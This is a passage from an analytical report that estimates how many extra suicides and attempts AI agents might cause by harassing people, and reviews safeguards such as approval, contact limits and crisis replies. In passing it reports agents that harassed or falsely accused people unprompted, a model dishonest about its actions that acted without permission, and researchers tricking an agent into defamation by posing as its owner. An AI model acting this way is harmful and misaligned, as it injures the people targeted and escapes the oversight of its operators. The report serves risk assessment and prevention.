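| Person directly affected | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who gets little publicity | 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Young person in a close-knit school or online community | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

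A value of 0.5 would mean that contagion causes a third of all attempts in such a community, which seems about as high as is plausible. For a death that gets wide coverage, a developer could calculate L with c at 1 and at 10 to see how much c changes the result, but the evidence doesn't support a central value.

### Stories of coping

Some media stories may lower the risk of suicide. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of alternatives. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined randomised trials in which some participants saw a story about a person who had got through a suicidal crisis, and the others saw material of similar length and style that was unrelated to suicide.

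Among people already vulnerable to suicide, those who saw the story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.39), based on six trials with 569 participants. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of those who saw the story had fewer suicidal thoughts than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The trials found no clear change in people's willingness to seek help.

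Because the trials assigned stories at random, they provide stronger evidence of cause than the studies of celebrity deaths. However, they followed people for four weeks at most and did not measure suicide attempts or deaths. The fact that an agent publishes hopeful stories therefore does not justify using a negative value of c.

### What the guidelines require

Safe-messaging guidelines are rules for discussing suicide publicly in ways that lower the risk of imitation and encourage people to seek help. The best known are from the World Health Organization (WHO), which updated its edition for media professionals in 2023. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that reports of a suicide can lead to others because readers identify with the person who died, begin to see suicide as a normal response to difficulties, or learn about a method. The main rules address these three mechanisms.

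| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method, the location and the contents of any note | Someone at risk may copy the details |
| Avoid prominent headlines and repeated stories | Repetition can make suicide seem normal |
| Do not romanticise the death or present it as a solution | A reader with similar problems may see it as a way out |
| Do not explain the death by a single cause | It is usually untrue, and others with the same problem may conclude that they are in danger |
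| Say where to find help, and include stories of coping | Readers in crisis learn that people recover and what they can do |

WHO also asks journalists to take special care after a celebrity's death and when interviewing bereaved people.

The #chatsafe guidelines are for young people who talk about suicide online. Researchers at Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute, developed them by asking experts and young people which advice to include, and updated them in 2023. The guidelines cover situations that newspaper rules do not, such as replying to a friend who may be suicidal or running a memorial page. They advise young people to think about who might see a post before sharing it, remove unsafe comments, and involve a trusted adult or professional when someone is in danger.

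An AI agent can both publish like a newspaper and reply like a friend. The National Elf Service suggests extending the #chatsafe approach to adults and to settings beyond social media.

### Whether the guidelines work

In *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether guidelines change what journalists write and whether suicides fall afterwards.

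Guidelines can change how journalists report suicide, but do not do so automatically. *Impact of media interventions* assessed 545 news articles published in Guyana between 2013 and 2023 against a 16-item WHO checklist. Journalists became less likely to describe methods or use stigmatising language and more likely to say where to get support, but they still followed few of the protective rules. The study attributes the improvements to years of contact with journalists rather than to any one intervention.

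The best-known evidence about suicides comes from Vienna. In mid-1987, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave newspapers guidelines and asked them to limit coverage of suicides on the city's subway. The review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of the year to three in the second, and that the numbers stayed low for years.

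If the underlying rate had stayed the same throughout 1987, the chance of three or fewer of the 22 events happening in the second half would have been about 1 in 2,300. But suicides on the subway had been rising since 1984, and people tend to start campaigns when a problem is at its worst, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the numbers stayed low for a long time. However, one evaluation found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports, and the figures do not show whether some people died by suicide elsewhere instead.

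Some journalists have argued that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they report suicide. That argument has some merit when a rule would keep important facts from the public. It is a weak reason for AI agents not to follow the guidelines, because leaving out a method or adding a helpline number takes almost no effort and rarely makes an article less informative.

### How AI companies handle suicide

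*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reviews what AI companies do when people express suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote it for a workshop with more than 50 participants from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups. Five of the six companies they compared had a public policy on suicide, and most of the systems gave people a crisis line. Some then offered calming exercises, while others refused to continue the conversation.

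The review covers chatbots whose own user is in distress, and it excludes products that other companies build on the same models. These limits matter for agents. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier that shows a crisis banner in the chat window, but someone who replies by email to an agent that is harassing them never sees that window. The banner would appear to the agent's operator, if to anyone.

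Several of the tests that Saltz and Leibowicz describe are still useful to agent developers. One team of mental health professionals checked six models for five behaviours: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking. Few of the models consistently gave practical support or invited the person to keep talking. Other tests found that chatbots handled a single explicit statement well but missed warning signs that built up over many messages. A RAND Corporation study found that one model was too restrictive and would not even answer a question about how many people die by suicide each year.

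*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 2,160 invented scenarios based on real cases of suicide, psychosis, addiction and other harms. Another model rated 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. It was given each reply without the earlier conversation, so it may have misrated some. Newer models could also perform quite differently.

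None of these tests measures whether a model follows the guidelines when it writes about someone else's death. A developer could test this by giving an agent invented deaths to write about and scoring the results with a checklist. *Quality of Media Reporting of Suicide in Nepal* (Sharma, Timasina and colleagues, 2022) similarly compared 165 newspaper articles with the WHO guidelines. The developer should report the results for each rule separately, because an article that described the method but followed the other nine of ten rules would still score 90%.

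The requirements below are adapted from the guidelines for three situations an agent may face.

### When an agent writes about a death

An agent should not state that a death was a suicide unless the family, an official or a reliable news organisation has confirmed it. It should never infer a suicide just because someone has stopped posting. A false report could terrify the person's family, and publishing one about a target is harassment.

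An agent writing about a suicide should follow the rules in the table above, write one article instead of several versions for different sites, and not test headlines to see which gets the most clicks. A person should approve the article before the agent publishes it.

Suppose an agent drafts the following about an invented person:

*Shamed moderator driven to suicide by online mob. Read the posts that pushed Alex Reed over the edge.*

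A better version would be:

*Alex Reed, who helped run the gardening forum for nine years, has died by suicide, the family has confirmed. Members had reported a harassment campaign against Reed, which the forum is investigating. Suicide rarely has a single cause. Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.*

The second version still mentions the harassment but doesn't present it as the whole explanation or send readers to the abusive posts. This distinction matters because a developer could misuse the rule about single causes to avoid blame. The rule limits how people describe a death in public, not what investigators, courts or reporters may find out about an agent's part in it.

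### When a target replies in distress

A target may say directly that they are thinking about suicide, or may say they feel trapped or are a burden to everyone. The agent should check the whole message history, since the signs may be spread over several days or accounts. If there is any reason for concern, it should stop all hostile or unwanted activity toward the person, including scheduled posts and messages to their family or employer.

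The agent should also alert a trained person. If the operator ordered the harassment, they may be pleased to hear that the target is suffering, so the alert also has to reach the developer or another independent party.

The agent should send one short reply. It should say that it is an AI system, take what the target said seriously, confirm that it has stopped, give a crisis line for the target's country if it knows the country, and offer a way to reach a human. It should encourage the target to talk to someone they trust. It should not defend the accusation, ask for proof of distress, promise secrecy or quote the reply anywhere.

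Good clinical practice for a chatbot is to keep the conversation open, but this is less suitable for an agent that has harassed someone, because the target may experience further messages as more harassment. It seems best for a human to take over, and for the agent to write again only if the target asks it to. If the target may be in immediate danger, the human should decide whether to contact emergency services. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or being held in hospital against their will.

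A person who faces fair criticism could pretend to be in distress to stop it. The agent should therefore pause its work and let a human decide whether it continues. A mayor who lied about being suicidal could delay an article about their expenses by a day or so, but that short delay is worth accepting to protect people who are telling the truth.

### When an attack resurfaces after a death

An agent that monitors the news may find an old attack on someone who has died and summarise it, or may repost it because interest in the person has risen. Other agents may still have the accusation in their memory files. The family will probably see these posts when their own risk of suicide is higher.

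Before publishing anything about a named person, an agent should check whether the person has recently died. If so, it should cancel scheduled posts about them, record the death in its memory, and avoid quoting or linking to the attack. A human can make an exception, for example for a news report about the harassment. The developer should hide the agent's own earlier attacks from the public but keep copies, because investigators and the family may need them.

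It seems reasonable to continue these restrictions for at least five months, since Fink and colleagues counted more suicides than expected in the five months after Robin Williams's death. A human should also review any later post, because an accusation can still hurt the family years after the death.

### An attack that follows every rule

The guidelines apply to how people talk about suicide, so an agent can follow all of them while harassing someone. Suppose an agent falsely accuses a teacher of stealing from pupils and emails the accusation to every parent. The email does not mention suicide, so it would pass a checklist based on the guidelines. The agent could also add a crisis line at the bottom, which would raise the email's score and might frighten the teacher more.

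The guidelines prohibit agents from encouraging a target to die by suicide, which is a very dangerous kind of attack. Otherwise, the rules for articles and reposts mainly lower c. Eliminating contagion completely would reduce the expected number of severe outcomes by only about 3% if c is 0.03, and by a third if c is 0.5. The rules for replying to a distressed target could also prevent some direct outcomes, but only if the target writes back, and many people in a crisis will not.

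## A worked estimate and its uncertainty

Every term in the formula now has at least a rough value, so a developer can multiply them together. The numbers in the example below are plausible but do not describe any real company.

### Extra deaths

Suppose a developer's agents run for 10 million agent-years and harass one person per 10,000 agent-years, for a total of 1,000 targets. If each agent does 2,000 tasks a year, that is one target per 20 million tasks. This rate is well inside the very wide range consistent with the recorded cases.

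Suppose 95% of the targets have a suicide risk of 10 per 100,000 a year and the other 5% have a risk of 200 per 100,000. The average is 19.5 per 100,000, slightly above the US adult rate of about 18. People who have recently gone to hospital after self-harm have about eight times the risk of the high-risk group, so that group is not extreme. Suppose also that harassment multiplies everyone's risk by 1.7 and that there is no contagion.

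| Group | Targets | Deaths expected without harassment | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 950 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| High risk | 50 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| All targets | 1,000 | 0.195 | 0.137 |

About half of the extra deaths come from the 5% at high risk. The chance of at least one extra death is 1 − exp(−0.137), or 13%. With ten times as many targets, the developer should expect 1.37 extra deaths, and the chance of at least one is about 75%.

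The relative risk of 1.7 is an odds ratio that Arnon and colleagues found for suicidality in American children aged 10 to 13, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.2. Of the 796 children who reported suicidality, 785 reported thoughts and 152 reported an attempt, so the ratio mostly reflects suicidal thoughts. Applying it to deaths and to adults is an assumption. Using 1.5, the central value suggested earlier for deaths, lowers the estimate from 0.137 to 0.098.

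The developer is more likely to hear of a suicide among the targets than to have caused an extra one. Adding the 0.195 deaths expected without the harassment to the expected extra deaths gives a total of 0.332, which means a 28% chance that at least one target dies by suicide within the year. If the assumptions are right, about 41% of such deaths would be extra, but nobody could tell which ones.

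### Extra attempts

The baseline for attempts can come directly from a survey. SAMHSA found that 0.9% of US adults attempted suicide in the past year, so we would expect nine of 1,000 adult targets to attempt suicide in a year without any harassment. A relative risk of 1.7 adds 6.3 expected attempts and gives a 99.8% chance of at least one extra attempt. The central relative risk for attempts, also 1.5, adds 4.5 expected attempts and gives a 99% chance of at least one.

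If 10% of the targets are adolescents, their higher baseline raises the number of extra attempts from 6.3 to 7.7.

Among the same 1,000 targets, an extra death is therefore unlikely, but an extra suicide attempt is nearly certain. A developer who reported only the 13% chance of an extra death would understate the harm.

### A range for each term

None of these inputs is known exactly, so each needs a range. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The ranges below are judgements, each with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

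| Term | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-years | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Targets per agent-year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Average baseline risk, per 100,000 | 10 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Relative risk minus one | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The recorded cases would allow a targeting rate as high as one per 17 agent-years. The table omits that rate on the assumption that the developer scans its logs and would have noticed the around 590,000 targets that rate implies. The table also omits contagion because it would add only a few percent if most targets are adults who get little publicity.

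The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) distinguishes uncertainty from variability. Variability is a real difference between people, such as the gap between the two risk groups, and more research would not remove it. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how many people the agents harass. The table covers only uncertainty; the average baseline already includes the differences between targets.

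Multiplying all the low values together would give a figure that is far too low, because it is very unlikely that every term is near the bottom of its range at once. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing values at random:

1. Draw one value for each term from its range, with values near the centre more likely.
2. Multiply the values to get one possible number of extra deaths.
3. Repeat many thousands of times.
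4. Sort the results and read off the median, the mean and the percentiles.

Here the draws follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits a term that is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low. The median result is 0.137 extra deaths, the same as in the simple calculation, and 90% of the results lie between about 0.005 and 3.7.

A lognormal distribution never reaches zero, so these draws exclude the possibility that harassment has no effect on deaths. A developer who gives that possibility a 10% chance can set the result to zero in a tenth of the draws, which lowers the mean by 10%.

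The EPA advises using more draws than seem necessary and checking that the results are stable. That matters here because a few very large results dominate the mean. With 1,000 draws, the mean would typically be wrong by about 23%, and with 100,000 by about 2%.

### Why the mean is larger than the median

If the true number of extra deaths is equally likely to be 0.0137, 0.137 or 1.37, the median is 0.137 but the mean is 0.51. The mean is higher because a tenfold increase from the median adds 1.23 deaths, while a tenfold decrease removes only 0.12.

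For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The ranges in the table give a σ of about 2, so the mean is e², or 7.4, times the median. The expected number of extra deaths is therefore about 1.0 instead of 0.137. This factor grows quickly with σ, from 1.6 when σ is 1 to 90 when σ is 3.

In a well-known example from astronomy, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, 2018) studied an equation that multiplies seven terms to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They drew each term at random from values other researchers had published. The results varied too widely for any single number to represent them. The median was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million, yet 30% of the results were below one.

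The mean of 1.0 is the right figure to compare with the cost of prevention, because it gives the large possibilities their full weight. It is a poor description of what will probably happen, since only about 16% of the draws exceed it. Using the mean in the formula for the chance of at least one death would wrongly give 63%. Calculating the chance separately for each draw and averaging the results gives about 27%. The simple estimate of 13% was too low because it ignored the uncertainty.

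The factor of 7.4 applies only if the central values are medians. If they are means and the terms are independent, their product is already the mean, and multiplying by 7.4 would count the uncertainty twice.

### Which terms drive the result

A sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. When a formula multiplies independent terms, the variances of their logarithms add, so each term's share is easy to calculate.

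| Term | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Targets per agent-year | 82% |
| Relative risk minus one | 10% |
| Agent-years | 4% |
| Average baseline risk | 4% |

Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from how often agents harass people, which is also the term a developer is best placed to measure. If better monitoring narrowed the range of that term from a factor of 20 either way to a factor of five, and the central value stayed the same, the mean would fall from about 1.0 to 0.32. Knowing the relative risk exactly would lower the mean only to 0.86. Monitoring could also show that the central value was too low, in which case the estimate should rise.

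The ranking depends on the ranges. A developer who has already counted harassment incidents reliably might find that the relative risk matters most.

These calculations also assume that the errors in the terms are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that this assumption is common but rarely justified. For example, a model that harasses people more often may also write crueller messages, so the estimates of the targeting rate and the relative risk could both be too low. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would raise the mean from about 1.0 to 1.8 without changing the median. EPA warns that such correlations matter most at the upper end of the results.

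Measuring the correlation between every pair of terms is hard, because five terms have ten pairs and ten terms have 45. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. A developer without a panel of experts can try a few different correlations and report how much the result changes.

### Correlated failure

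Agents can also fail together. Thousands of them may run on the same model, so one bad update can change how they all behave on the same day. The formula for the chance of at least one death gives the wrong answer in this case because it assumes that outcomes are independent.

Suppose the expected number of extra deaths is one a year for each of two developers. The first developer's deaths would come from incidents unrelated to each other. The second has a 10% chance each year of a faulty release that would cause ten extra deaths on average, and otherwise causes none.

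| Outcome in a year | Unrelated incidents | Possible faulty release |
|---|---|---|
| At least one extra death | 63% | 10% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 5.4% |

The developer that might have a faulty release will usually look safer. It has a 59% chance of going five years without an extra death, compared with less than 1% for the other developer. A good record is therefore weak evidence against this kind of risk.

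At the risk per target used above, ten extra deaths would require about 73,000 targets. If 10 million agents are running, fewer than one in 100 would have to harass somebody to reach that number before the developer withdrew the release.

One faulty release occurred in July 2025, when an update to xAI's chatbot Grok restored old instructions for handling posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* describes a reply in which Grok gave a name for a person in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating children's deaths. Grok was answering users rather than pursuing targets, but an agent with the same fault could have sent the accusation to her employer.

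Testing can catch such a problem before release. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is harassment, but the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was the kind that publishes without asking.

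Research on forecasting gives some idea of how similar the errors of separate agents can be. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

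Using models from several companies may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that such results depend on what we would expect from independent models. Two models may both fail on a question because it is hard. Forecasting errors are also very different from harassment, so these correlations should not go into the estimate, but they are a reason to include a faulty release as a separate scenario.

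To do this, the developer can estimate the yearly chance of such a release, how long it would stay live and how many people it would reach. The simulation then needs an extra step that decides in each draw whether the release happens. Before adding this step, the developer should remove the harm from faulty releases from the ordinary targeting rate.

### Checks against outside totals

National statistics are too coarse to confirm an estimate of this size. Based on SAMHSA's survey, about three million Americans aged 12 or over attempted suicide in 2025, so 6.3 extra attempts would be undetectable. Even 590,000 targets would mean only about 80 extra deaths, and the US total can change by a few hundred by chance.

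National totals can still show that an estimate is far too high. US suicide deaths rose by only about 250 in 2025, so if an estimate implied that agents had caused 5,000 extra deaths there that year, the developer would have to explain the difference. Murray and colleagues recommend the same kind of check. They say a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage needs review if yearly totals show no effect.

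Incident counts offer a more direct check on the targeting rate. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report about incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. One thousand targets would be a few percent of those tens of thousands of incidents, which is at least possible. If there were 590,000 targets, companies would have missed or not reported nearly all of the cases. The comparison is rough because the total covers many kinds of misconduct and may include tests.

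A developer can also check the estimate against the complaints it receives. If one target in 20 would complain, 1,000 targets should produce about 50 complaints a year. A developer that has received none may have overestimated the number of targets, or may have given targets no way to find out whom to contact.

Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a model when nobody can validate the whole. A developer could forecast how many harassment incidents its log scans will find in the next three months, then count them. This would test the term that contributes most of the uncertainty, without waiting for anyone to be seriously harmed. Outside specialists can check the other terms. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), an expert reviewed the values in each baseline model and suggested corrections. A suicide researcher could review the baseline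 and relative risks in the same way.

It also helps to build a second estimate in a different way, for example from complaints instead of tests. If the two differ by a factor of 100, the developer has an assumption to investigate. Jackson and colleagues add that models can give different totals and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for a decision.

### Signs of a bad estimate

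The simulation could not reliably give even one significant figure, so an estimate of "0.1365 extra deaths" is far too precise. A more honest summary would be a median of about 0.1, a mean of about 1 and a 90% range from 0.005 to 4. Adding more terms to the model can make the false precision worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that a detailed model can seem accurate when its details rest on poor data.

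An estimate of zero is particularly suspect. As noted earlier, a test of 3,000 runs without an incident is compatible with a rate of 0.1% per task. At that rate, an agent doing 2,000 tasks a year would harass an average of two people a year, which is 20,000 times the rate assumed here.

A developer may also argue that harassment is impossible because the agent has no email account. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an argument cannot reduce the probability to zero. If X is the harmful event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

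P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

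The same correction would barely change the 13% chance of an extra death, because a one in 1,000 possibility is small by comparison. It matters when a developer claims that the risk is negligible, for example because its agent has no email, since the agent might still be able to comment on a public website.

Double counting makes an estimate too high. For example, adding the 50 high-risk people to a total that already includes them would give 0.207 extra deaths instead of 0.137. A developer would also double count by taking the relative risk from people who suffered months of abuse and then multiplying it to allow for long campaigns.

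### Whether a guess is worse than no number

Some critics would say that nobody should make an estimate this uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about forecasts of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a sound probability needs either similar past events or a reliable theory. Without either, they say, numerical forecasts are only "feelings dressed up as numbers", but people trust them more than verbal ones because they look scientific.

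They also argue that a good record on other forecasts does not make someone's estimates of rare events trustworthy. A forecaster who knew every true probability but never gave a figure below 1% would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster.

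The risk from harassment can be estimated more reliably than the risk of extinction, because suicide rates come from official records and researchers have followed thousands of bullied people. The objection applies mainly to the number of targets and to the assumption that harassment by agents affects people the way harassment by humans does. A developer can measure the number of targets within months.

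The objection is much stronger against the mean. About 64% of the mean of 1.0 comes from the highest 5% of the draws, where there is the least evidence. If the developer widened the range for the targeting rate from a factor of 20 either way to a factor of 100, the mean would rise from about 1 to about 10, even with no new reports of harm. The chance of at least one extra death would rise only from 27% to about 32%. The mean alone is therefore not enough to justify an expensive decision, and a developer who reports it should also show how it changes with the ranges.

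A developer that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release the agent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. A company that releases an agent without an estimate has still judged the risk acceptable, but nobody else can examine its reasons.

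Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. A developer that forecasts 1,000 targets and then finds 20,000 in its logs was clearly wrong, whereas almost any result would fit a forecast that harassment will be "rare". *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people track who has been accurate. Developers can check forecasts of incidents this way because they can count incidents every month, but they can hardly check forecasts of deaths, since even a good one may go unconfirmed for decades.

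Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such forecasts to justify public policy, especially policy that restricts people's freedom, but accept that they may help companies make their own decisions. They also want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. A developer can do this by publishing each range and its source. The estimate is then good enough to show that the targeting rate needs to be measured first, but not to prove that an agent is safe.

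## Reducing the risk and deciding what remains acceptable

A developer can lower the expected harm by reducing any term in the formula that it controls. If agents harass fewer people, every kind of harm falls. A smaller dose lowers the relative risk, and help after an attack may lower it further. A developer has little influence over the baseline risk of strangers. Some risk will remain whatever the developer does, so somebody has to decide whether it is low enough to release the agent.

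### Written rules and training

AI companies write down how their models should behave and train them accordingly. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives OpenAI's own fixed rules more authority than instructions from the companies and people who use the model, and gives text from a web page or a tool no authority by default. Shapira and colleagues posed as an agent's owner and tricked it into defaming someone. This would be harder to do if the agent treated messages from unverified senders like text from a web page.

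The document lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error in carrying out a task. It also tells models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in details missing from their instructions while controlling the effects on the outside world. An operator who tells an agent only to blog frequently leaves it to decide nearly everything that matters to the people it writes about.

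Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same request, then choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Suppose 1,000 operators each ask an agent for the home address of someone who has stopped answering them. Perhaps 980 have a harmless reason and 20 are stalkers. Giving out the address would save the 980 some effort but could endanger the 20 people being stalked. The agent could instead offer to send one polite message through a public contact form, which would be enough for most of the 980 and would give a stalker very little help. This exercise is useful against harassment that an operator requests, but not against attacks that an agent starts on its own.

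Both companies also prohibit harassment in their usage policies, which apply to operators. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling a user's account, banning their other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Bans could reduce the risk by limiting how many times an operator can try a request. If a request works 5% of the time, an operator who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, but a ban after five attempts would cut that to 23%.

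The evidence that written rules prevent harassment is mixed. OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and GPT-5.4 still produced harassing text in about 63 of every 100,000 replies. An agent attacked Scott Shambaugh despite having a rule against being an asshole, and Anthropic's ban on destructive submissions did not stop the false homicide tip. It would be easier to test a narrower rule, such as one against publishing any factual claim about a named private person until a human has approved the exact text.

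### Human approval before publication

Operator approval should work best against unprompted attacks and careless accusations, because the operator usually wants neither. It does not stop an operator who ordered the attack. Nobody seems to have measured how much harassment it prevents.

Requiring the operator's approval will fail if the software asks for it too often. The operator in the matplotlib case disliked answering the agent's questions and might have approved the article without reading it. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves publishing something about a named private person or writing to them uninvited. An agent that does 2,000 tasks a year and asks only about these would ask about twice a year, which is rare enough for the operator to read each request. If it asked about every email, most operators would soon click "yes" automatically.

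A developer's own staff could not check every request, because ten million agents would produce 20 million a year, enough to occupy about 370 full-time reviewers at two minutes each. It seems best for operators to approve routine messages and for staff to review only those that a classifier flags as threats or accusations. The approval screen should show the exact text, everyone who will receive it and the source of each claim, and the agent should not publish if nobody responds to the approval request.

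A developer can also remove the tool, as Anthropic did with live internet access after the false tip. Many agents do not need a public blog or the ability to email strangers.

### Contact limits and fast stopping

A limit on messages to one person can backfire if the agent moves on to new people, so a developer should also limit how many strangers an agent can contact. A reasonable default is one uninvited message per person, with no follow-up unless they reply. If someone asks an agent to stop, all of the operator's agents should stop contacting them.

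These limits do not help when 50 agents send one message each. A developer has to count contacts by target as well as by agent to catch that. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment* recommends that social media platforms combine several signals to detect coordinated attacks. A developer could look for new accounts, hostile wording, requests to stop, and several agents writing about the same private person within a few hours. It could replace names with codes in these records so that a leak would not expose who is under attack. Common names will cause some false alarms, and one developer cannot see agents that run on another company's model.

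Stopping an agent quickly matters because it can keep sending messages without rest. An agent that sends one every 30 minutes will send two if the developer stops it within an hour, but 288 if it runs for six days, as the matplotlib agent did after its attack. The developer should also take down whatever the agent published and ask search engines to remove it, though copies may survive elsewhere.

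### Filters and prompts to reconsider

Platforms can reduce how much abuse a target sees even when the AI agent's developer does nothing. In *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*, the free-expression group PEN America and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports propose that platforms automatically move likely abuse to a separate folder. The target could read it, ignore it or let somebody else go through it. Reporting and blocking work only after the target has seen the abuse, often repeatedly.

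The success of email spam filters is encouraging, but abuse may be harder to filter. People mostly agree on what spam is, whereas PEN America points out that they often disagree about what counts as abuse. Hiding threats can also be dangerous. In a survey cited by PEN America, 20% of women journalists reported offline attacks connected to online abuse. A friend or employer should therefore check the filtered messages for credible threats. Consumer Reports recommends features for delegating this work and documenting the abuse.

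Quarantining an agent's messages to the target does not stop the agent from writing to the target's employer, and many may still reach the target. If an agent sends 1,000 messages and the filter catches 90%, the target still receives 100.

The evidence is better on prompts that ask people to reconsider a hostile post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a randomised experiment at Twitter in which users who saw such a prompt went on to post 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who did not. The effect is real but small, and it may not carry over to agents, which have no embarrassment to appeal to. The nearest equivalent for agents is a separate model that checks each draft and can block it. A developer should measure how well that works instead of assuming the same 6% reduction.

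### Help for the target

Every message from an agent should state that an AI system wrote it, name the developer and explain how to make the agent stop. This label tells the target whom to contact, though the experiments on rude machines give little reason to think that it makes abuse hurt much less.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, already requires their developers to publish a way for people to contact them (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to telling outsiders how to report serious incidents. Neither provision guarantees a harassed person a quick reply. A developer could promise to suspend the agent's contact with the person as soon as a complaint arrives and to have a human review the complaint within a day.

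GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. For harassment, the developer needs to be able to link an agent to a real operator but does not have to publish the operator's name. Critics could then stay anonymous unless someone made a serious complaint against them.

The crisis lines and replies covered earlier may also help some targets in distress.

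### Why protecting everyone usually works better

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed in the 1980s that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. A measure that prevents many cases may therefore do very little for each person it covers, which Rose called the prevention paradox. In the worked example, harassment adds 7 in 100,000 to the typical target's risk of death, and no single target would notice if that added risk were halved.

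The table shows several measures applied to the same 1,000 targets, 50 of whom are at high risk. The calculations use the same relative risk of 1.7 and an assumed 5% chance of a suicide attempt in a year for the high-risk group, which leaves about 0.7% for the others. The effects of the measures are also assumed, because no study has tested these measures on agents.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Extra deaths | Extra attempts |
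|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.137 | 6.3 |
| Human approval | Prevents half of all incidents | 0.068 | 3.2 |
| Contact limits and fast stopping | Lower the relative risk to 1.5 | 0.098 | 4.5 |
| Perfect screening | Protects all 50 high-risk people | 0.067 | 4.6 |
| Realistic screening | Protects 45% of high-risk people and 10% of the others | 0.098 | 5.1 |
| Complaint route | One target in 20 complains, which halves their extra risk | 0.133 | 6.1 |

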